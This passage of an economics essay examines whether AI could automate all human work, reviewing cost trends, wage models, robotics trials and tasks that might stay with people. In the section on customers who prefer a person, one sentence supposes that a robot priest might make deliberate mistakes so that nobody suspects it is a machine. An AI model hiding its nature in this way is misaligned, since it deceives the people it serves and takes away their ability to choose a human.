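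The price falls fastest just after AI first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. Investors have also let AI companies run at a loss, and this subsidy may explain some of the fall, as Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on their article, but it can't explain most of it. If companies had gone from charging the full cost to charging a tenth of it, that would account for less than a single year's fall.

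Other estimates are lower. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and more competition. But over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models were larger and reasoned for longer.

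*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that, for models of the same quality, prices fell by only about half each year over 2025 and 2026. The price of a completed task stopped falling because AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's figures may differ so much from Roodman and Bye's partly because Zhu covers the whole market, while they follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. The exact rates are also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly change in price differed by a factor of about 1.6.

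### Whether falling prices outrun rising accuracy costs

In the table above, each halving of the human work makes the AI ten times as expensive. If AI gets 13 times cheaper every year, a firm that spends the same amount each year can afford another halving about every 11 months. That would take 18 months if prices fell 4.7-fold a year, and just over three years if they halved each year. The human share of the work keeps shrinking at any of these rates, and it doesn't have to reach zero for AI to replace people, because AI only needs to match their accuracy. So if prices keep falling and more spending keeps reducing errors, the rising cost of accuracy can only delay full automation.

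AI's accuracy may level off below a person's, so that spending more on data and computing power hardly reduces errors, for instance because the images it is given don't contain the information it needs. Cheaper data and computing power then won't help until someone finds a better method.

Another assumption is that all the costs fall together. Benchmark prices include the cost of running the model but not the cost of the engineers, the training data and the people who check the results. In the bookkeeping example, a 13-fold fall in the AI's price reduces the total cost of checking a set of accounts from $17.50 to $3.65, which is less than a fivefold fall. A second 13-fold fall would reduce it only to about $2.59. A lower AI price doesn't make the human checking cheaper, but greater accuracy could, by allowing people to check only a sample of the AI's work.

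The tasks that matter most to full automation are those AI can't do yet. AI will probably do them first with the newest and most expensive models, so it may initially cost far more than a person. A 1,000-fold gap would close in under three years if AI prices fell 13-fold a year, and in about ten years if they halved each year. Delays of this length matter a great deal to workers, but they are short for a question about what AI will eventually do.

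Thompson and colleagues doubt that costs will keep falling quickly. The performance of microprocessors, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. The specialised chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but the components of both kinds are approaching the size of atoms, which limits further progress. So far, better algorithms have mattered much more than better chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training computing power would have, while the gain from more efficient hardware was equivalent to a 45-fold increase. Algorithms have limits too, but nobody knows how close AI is to them.

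### Comparative advantage when computing power is scarce

A firm may also leave a task to people because computing power is limited and it has a better use for the AI. The economist David Ricardo used the same reasoning to show why a country can gain from importing goods that it could make more efficiently itself. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version of this argument in which AI is as far above people as people are above ants, and might still gain from trading with people.

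Suppose each case at a law firm needs one contract review and one client interview. In an hour, a computer can do 20 reviews or 4 interviews, while a person can do 2 reviews or 1 interview. The computer is faster at both tasks, but the firm gives up five reviews for every interview the computer does and only two for every interview a person does. People therefore have a comparative advantage in interviews. If the firm has 100 hours of human work and 5 hours of computer time, it completes the most cases by having people do all the interviews and the computer do all the reviews.

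This division of work ends when there is much more computing power. The table shows the best the firm can do with 100 hours of human work and different amounts of computer time. Pay is in cases, so someone who earns 0.5 an hour could buy the legal work for one case with two hours' pay.

| Computer-hours | Cases completed | Interviews done by people | Pay per hour of human work | People's share of income |
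|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| 50 | 250 | 40% | 0.83 | 33% |
| 500 | 1,750 | 6% | 0.83 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 16,750 | 0.6% | 0.83 | 0.5% |

With 50 computer-hours, the computer could do up to 1,000 reviews, but reviews are useless without interviews and people can do only 100 interviews, so the computer does interviews too. People keep interviewing because each hour they spend saves a quarter of an hour of computer time, and the firm is willing to pay them what that time is worth. Comparative advantage still determines which task people do, but it no longer prevents the computer from doing that task too.

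### Bottleneck work and supplementary work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that AI can do every task with some finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if continued economic growth requires either more of it or a limitless rise in its value. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays the same and its value stays below some limit.

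Bottleneck work is much like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model. Restrepo's possible examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. His possible examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics. Which tasks belong in which group depends partly on what people will want in the future, so these lists are only guesses.

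As computing power grows, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If some of that work were done only by people, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold the economy back, as interviews would in the law firm. Ricardo's principle allows this, because even in his example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise, and a much larger country may produce both goods. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does scientific research.

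AI might never take over some of the supplementary work, even though it could do it. Suppose replacing a hotel receptionist takes $40 worth of computing power an hour, and receptionists earn $25 an hour. Hotels would keep employing people, and companies would use the computing power for tasks where it is worth more. Premise 5 would then be false for receptionists, no matter how much computing power there was.

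This depends on there always being a more valuable use for computing power. In Restrepo's model, people never have enough of everything, so extra computing power always produces something they want. Thompson and colleagues object that people's wants may change as they get richer, and that people may have enough of some things. If people had all the food, energy and research they wanted, spare computing power could be used to do receptionists' work.

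### What people would earn

In Restrepo's model, wages end up tied to the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. For people who do the same work as AI, the rule is

wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to replace the worker

Workers earn the most by doing the task in which an hour of their work saves the most AI computer time. In the law firm, an hour of interviewing saves 15 minutes of computer time and an hour of reviewing saves only 6, so people do the interviews. For supplementary work that AI doesn't do, this formula gives an upper limit on wages. If receptionists asked for more than $40 an hour, hotels would replace them with AI.

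Wages therefore stop growing while the economy continues to grow, and people's share of income shrinks towards zero, as it does in the table. But total wages never fall below what they would be in an economy without AI. Restrepo argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In the law firm, 100 hours of human work can always complete 67 cases without a computer, so pay can't fall below 0.67 per hour, however fast computers become.

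The argument fails if the zone also needs something that AI uses, such as land or energy. The workers would then have to outbid data centres for it. Horses could still pull carts after lorries were invented, but people mostly stopped keeping them once their work was worth less than their feed and stabling. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects it to be limited, partly because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

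Thompson and colleagues add that the comparison is with an economy that has no AI, so it doesn't show that workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation. Workers could lose, as they do in Growiec's model once machines can do the last step. In the law firm with 50 computer-hours, pay is 1 while only people can do interviews, because each extra interview completes a case. Pay falls to 0.83 once the computer can do interviews too.

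Whether wages drop suddenly like this depends on what limits automation. If AI can't yet do a task but there is plenty of computing power, firms automate the task as soon as someone works out how, and wages can fall suddenly. If AI can already do the task but computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually as computing power grows. In Restrepo's model, total wages rise throughout this second case, though workers in particular occupations may lose income for a while.

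### How scarce computing power is

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, although total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how long the scarcity might last. A human brain may perform the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and the world's AI chips could perform about 10²¹, according to a 2023 estimate. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain to do a person's work, those chips could have replaced at most 100,000 people. To match all eight billion people, capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, this would take until between 2035 and 2040. AI may need far more or far less computing power than a brain, so the true date could be very different.

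Restrepo assumes that computing power keeps growing, but companies build data centres only if they expect to make money from them. Thompson and colleagues point out that many tasks would still cost far more with AI than with people. If the cost of AI fell too slowly, companies might never find it profitable to build enough computing power to automate those tasks, and computing power could stop growing while people were still doing them.

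## Tasks that might never be automated

Cheaper computing power won't automate a task that no machine can do, or one that customers refuse to leave to a machine. Premise 6 of the argument for full automation is that no task needs a human and new tasks for people do not appear faster than machines can take them over. A single permanent exception would disprove the strongest version of the claim. The usual candidates are hands-on work, tasks too complex for any machine, work that people want a person to do, and tasks that don't exist yet.

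### Moravec's paradox and Polanyi's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts and intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that animals' senses and movements had evolved for so long that people do very difficult things without noticing. He thought abstract reasoning was so recent that people are still bad at it, which makes it feel harder than it is.

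The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Few cyclists, for example, can say how they keep their balance. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit. David Autor named Polanyi's observation "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain why computers had taken over bookkeeping but not cooking. Programmers had to write down every step, and nobody could write down the steps of a task that people do by feel. Nearly all physical skill is tacit, and so is much knowledge that has little to do with the body, such as a comedian's sense of which joke will work.

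Polanyi's paradox explains the limits of hand-written programs much better than those of machines that learn. Nobody can state the rules for recognising a cat, but a neural network can learn to recognise one from labelled photographs. The remaining obstacle is a shortage of examples, because people seldom record what they do intuitively.

Moravec's paradox has held up better, although its original explanation, that machines struggle with skills that evolved long ago, needs revising. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that machines will struggle with a skill if it is old and being better at it greatly helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Evolution can't have stored such skills directly in our genes, because by Erdil's estimate the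 brain holds about 250,000 times as much information as the genome. It must instead have improved the brain's design and how it learns, which may be why a baby learns to grasp things with so little practice.

From this, Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate much of mathematical research and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Two years later, AI has proved famous conjectures and no robot does a plumber's job, so the predicted order looks right so far.

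In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and deciphering a lost script is hard for both, but researchers rarely mention such tasks because they find them uninteresting. Recognising objects was once a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for computers. Then, around 2012, deep learning made computers much better at it, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book. Narayanan warns that robotics could improve just as suddenly.

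Erdil and Narayanan disagree about whether anyone can predict the order in which AI will master tasks, but neither gives a reason to think that AI will never be able to do physical work. Evolution produced hands and the brains that control them, so the argument from the brain applies to plumbing as much as to mathematics.

### Robots in late 2026

Robots do best in places that people have arranged for them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that about five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, and most of them repeat programmed movements. General-purpose robots, whose software learns to handle unfamiliar objects and places, are a better test of whether machines could do all physical work.

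On production lines, these robots do a few narrow tasks fairly reliably. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. Humanoid robots using it at two Mercedes-Benz plants picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in the order the line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). Google didn't disclose how many attempts this covers or how fast the robots worked. With a 96% success rate, a robot that did one task a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and somebody would have to deal with each failure.

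Some robots are already more reliable than that at very repetitive work. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a trial at an electronics manufacturer in which a robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker. If the attempts were independent, the robot's true error rate at that task was probably below 0.13%. Another company's robots separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, but only for one type of fabric and one kind of product. That company's general manager, Lou Lingtong, said humanoid robots did individual processes well but couldn't run a whole production flow without people.

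Homes are harder because nobody has arranged them for a robot. The American company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes that were new to them, on chores such as making beds and tidying living rooms. Salvador reports that the robots finished the whole chore in 56% of trials. They had first been trained on Figure's data about human behaviour and had then practised the chores elsewhere. With the same practice but without the earlier training, they succeeded only 9% of the time. So machines can learn a good deal from records of what people do, even when those people couldn't have explained it. Figure's rival 1X is selling a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote human expert to supervise unfamiliar chores.

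Scores are lower still on tests designed to be unfamiliar. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, one model's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in its training. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five general robot models on everyday common-sense tasks they hadn't been trained on. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and all of them failed completely at object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Babies usually learn this in their first year, so Moravec's comparison still holds in at least this respect. But the models failed because they couldn't use what they had seen earlier, which seems more like a missing feature than a permanent limit.

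Robots can also go from complete failure to frequent success in one model generation. Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised the success rate at closing a toolbox from 0% to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Google ran these tests itself, and 52% is far too low for a cleaning job. Still, the results suggest that if robots always fail at a task today, that is only weak evidence that they will never do it.

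### If some physical work stays out of reach

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out what would happen if machines could never do certain physical tasks. In Restrepo's model, AI can do every task with a finite amount of computing power, so it eventually takes part in all the work that growth depends on. Bara divides work into mental and physical tasks and allows some essential physical tasks to need infinite computing power. In the simplest version, output is

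Y = A × M^(1−β) × P^β

where *M* is the amount of mental work, *P* is the amount of physical work, *A* is general productivity, and *β* (beta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how important physical work is. If only people can do the physical work, they receive a share β of all income forever, however much computing power there is. This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between mental and physical work is 1. If it were lower, people's share would rise towards 100% as computing power grew.

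But giving a task an infinite cost just assumes that no machine can do it. Bara's model shows what would follow from a permanent physical bottleneck without providing evidence that one exists. If every cost is finite, people permanently keep some of the essential physical work only if computing power stops growing before machines can take over all of it.

In Bara's numerical example, physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as mental work, and the supply of computing power grows by about 22% a year. AI can then do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. These dates are only illustrative, and small changes to the assumptions change them a lot. Bara's estimates of the computing power needed for each kind of work allow a gap of anywhere from 100-fold to ten-million-fold, and the example uses the largest. With a 100-fold gap, AI could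 do all the physical work after about 35 years.

The growth rate matters just as much. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate reported by Epoch AI, even the ten-million-fold gap would delay the automation of physical work by only about 19 years. The example has only about 500,000 workers, and replacing the whole world's workforce would add roughly nine years at that faster rate. These figures exclude the time needed to build the robots.

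### Tasks of unlimited complexity

Machines might improve forever and still never do every task, if there were always more complex tasks left to automate. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide work into tasks much smaller than those in O\*NET. Teaching economics, for example, includes planning a lecture, understanding students' questions and reading their facial expressions. They define a task's complexity as the computing power a machine needs to do it. In their model, machines can do every task up to a certain complexity at any given time, and this frontier rises exponentially.

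If there is a most complex task, the frontier reaches it in finite time and machines can then do everything. If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh represent the unlimited case with a Pareto distribution, a curve that economists also use to describe large fortunes, because a few extreme values lie far above all the rest:

share of tasks left to people = I^(−λ)

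Here *I* is the complexity of the hardest task machines can do, on a scale where the simplest task has complexity 1. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how quickly tasks become rarer as complexity increases. If *I* grows at rate *g*, the share left to people shrinks at the constant rate *λ* × *g*.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can do 60.8% of tasks at the start, which leaves 39.2% to people. In the unlimited case, the human share shrinks by 1% a year. In their main scenario with a limit, it falls linearly to zero over 20 years.

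| Year | Share left to people, limited complexity | Share left to people, unlimited complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 19.6% | 35.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 32.1% |
| 100 | 0% | 14.4% |
| 500 | 0% | 0.3% |

The share in the right-hand column halves about every 69 years and never reaches zero. But this guarantees people a task forever only if there are infinitely many tasks. If the list had 18,838 tasks, as O\*NET's does, people would have less than one task left after about 890 years.

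A decline of 1% a year also implies that a huge number of tasks are extremely complex. If the frontier doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, machines would need ten times as much computing power to take over just 6% of the tasks that people still did.

Even if some tasks are never automated, that might not keep wages up. With Korinek and Suh's figures, if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages eventually fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work. This happens because there are more workers than the remaining human-only tasks need, so the rest have to compete with machines.

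The best argument against unlimited complexity is that people have to be able to do these tasks too. A brain can do only a finite amount of computation in a career, and the same is true of a thousand brains working together for fifty years. If tasks kept getting more complex forever, they would eventually be too complex for people. A machine might need far more computing power than a brain to do the same task, but if it could imitate a brain, even very inefficiently, there would be a limit to how much it needed.

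It is therefore hard to argue that the work people can do has unlimited complexity. Even if complexity has a limit, full automation isn't guaranteed, because computing power might stop growing before machines reach that limit. Korinek and Suh also suggest that the unlimited case could represent a society that chooses not to let machines do the remaining tasks, even though they could.

### When customers want a person

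Someone who wants to confess to a priest may refuse to confess to a machine, even one that gives wiser advice. Korinek and Suh call work like this "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples.

Whether a task is beyond AI can depend on how one describes it. AI may be able to comfort a troubled person, but if the task is for another human being to listen, no improvement in AI will be enough, because the human being is part of what the customer wants. A perfect copy of a Rembrandt is worth far less than the original for a similar reason. One way to tell the two kinds of task apart is to ask whether customers would feel cheated if they later learned that a machine had done the work. Most people wouldn't mind if a machine had checked their tax return, but many would mind if it had written a friend's letter of condolence to them.

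Grace and colleagues' survey excluded such preferences. That is reasonable for predicting what AI will be able to do, but for predicting whether people will have any work left, it omits some of the work most likely to last.

People often say they would rather deal with a person, but many choose a machine when it is cheaper or more convenient. After sound films arrived in the late 1920s, American cinemas dismissed most of the musicians who had accompanied silent films, roughly 20,000 of them. The musicians' union ran advertisements urging the public to demand live music, but audiences still went to the sound films. Similarly, bank customers moved from tellers to phones, and most readers accept machine translations when the alternative is paying a translator.

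Some people still pay a great deal for live music, although they can listen to recordings for almost nothing. A preference for human performers can therefore last even when the alternative is far cheaper. But this preference supports far fewer musicians than cinemas once did, because people pay for live music on special occasions rather than as everyday entertainment. These cases involve older machines and simpler services, so they are only a rough guide to how people will treat AI.

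Falling AI prices can put only limited pressure on a preference for humans. Suppose a piano lesson costs $50 with a teacher and $20 with an AI system, a difference of $30. If AI lessons become free, the difference grows to $50, and it can't grow further unless teachers raise their prices. A parent who thinks a human teacher is worth $60 more than the AI will keep paying for one.

However, Korinek and Suh give two reasons why nostalgic jobs might not last. First, machines may become so much better that people can no longer justify employing humans, for instance if AI judges are clearly fairer than human ones. Second, people may be unable to tell machines from humans. A robot priest might even make deliberate mistakes to avoid suspicion. Customers who care about being served by a human would still not get what they want, but they would find it hard to enforce that preference.

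### When the law requires a person

The law reserves some roles for people partly so that someone can be held responsible for the result. A surgeon can lose a licence and a company director can go to prison, but nobody can usefully punish a program. But companies can be held responsible for their machines, and governments can change the law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment that took effect in 2022, an automated driving system can meet this requirement if the country's law allows it.

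Such rules are harder to defend the more they cost. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The government starts holding automation back in year 14 of the scenario in which machines would otherwise do everything by year 20. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but the economy eventually loses almost all of the output that full automation would have made possible. Reserving only courts and parliaments for people would probably cost much less, unless slow courts held up everyone else.

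Another of Korinek and Suh's simulations combines fast automation with a long tail of tasks that only people do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse at first because automation makes labour abundant faster than the economy can build machines. They begin to recover around year nine, once there are enough machines to make human work scarce again. Human-only tasks could therefore support wages in the long run without preventing a severe fall first.

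A legal requirement can also keep a person in a role even if AI does most of the work. If AI drafted every ruling and a judge signed 400 of them in an eight-hour day, the judge would have 72 seconds for each but would still legally be the one who decided.

### Whether people would keep the new tasks

Even if machines could do every task that exists today, people might find work in tasks that don't exist yet. In a model Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018, automation moves old tasks from people to machines, while innovation creates new, more complex tasks that people are better at. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labour becomes cheaper relative to machines, so inventors gain less from automating people's work and more from creating new tasks for them. Under some conditions, this keeps people's share of income steady in the long run, even though machines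 eventually take over each task. AI could therefore learn to do any given task without ever doing all of them at once.

New work has been important in the past. Autor and co-authors compared US census job titles from different decades and estimated that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. But a new title doesn't necessarily mean a new kind of task. A mechanic or an electrician in 1940 would have recognised much of what a wind turbine technician does. Autor and co-authors also found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since about 1980 than before, while technologies that create new work have not increased demand more strongly to compensate.

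Korinek and Suh doubt that new jobs involve any new basic activities. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI models. The job didn't exist before the models did, but it consists of old activities such as deciding what one wants, writing a draft, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If machines can do all the basic activities, they should be able to do any new combination of them.

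This argument probably makes new jobs look easier to automate than they are, because an AI system can do each part of a job well and still fail at the whole. But combining the parts is difficult in old jobs too, so this difficulty may delay the automation of new work without making it harder to automate than old work.

In the past, people usually had a new task to themselves for years. Somebody had to understand the task well enough to design a machine for it, and then build the machine and sell it. A general AI model may need only a description of the task and a few examples. If new tasks appear at a steady rate, the number that people have at any time is

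tasks done by people = new tasks per year × years before machines take over each one

If 200 new tasks appear each year and each stays with people for 30 years, people have 6,000 tasks to do at any time. If AI takes over each new task after six months, they have only 100. To keep 6,000, people would need 12,000 new tasks a year, 60 times as many. AI might help people invent new products and services faster, but it would probably also help automate the work of providing them.

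*Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) argues that expertise is worth money only if it is scarce and serves a purpose people value. This leads to a similar conclusion, because a skill won't stay scarce for long if AI can learn it within months and companies can run a million copies of that AI.

The strongest argument that some new tasks might never be automated is that they will need a person for reasons other than AI's inability to do them. As people get richer, they might invent new sports, ceremonies or kinds of companionship in which the point is that a human takes part. Those tasks could last as long as people keep that preference, while new tasks that people do only because AI hasn't learned them yet are temporary.

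### When the last human step has gone

It may be hard to tell whether even a single occupation has been fully automated. Passengers in automatic lifts press the buttons themselves, so they do part of the lift operator's old work without pay. Self-service tills and online forms have also moved work from employees to customers.

A very small amount of supervision can also remain for a long time. If one person goes from supervising ten robots to a hundred and then a thousand, the human time needed for an hour of robot work falls from six minutes to 36 seconds and then to less than four seconds. Paid human time per unit of output is therefore a better measure of the change than whether anyone is still involved. It should include the time of people who build and repair the robots. Otherwise, a firm could seem to automate its work completely just by buying services from other firms that employ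 people.

It also isn't always clear who is working. Two people may type the same request for a film into an AI, but the one who watches the film at home is a customer, while the one who asks for ten films, chooses the best and sells it is doing a job.

A person's presence doesn't mean that the work depends on them. Someone supervising robots who hasn't intervened for a year may be unnecessary, or may be the only person who could prevent a disaster next month. The firm could find out by leaving the robots unsupervised, but if one person supervises a thousand robots, removing that person would save very little.
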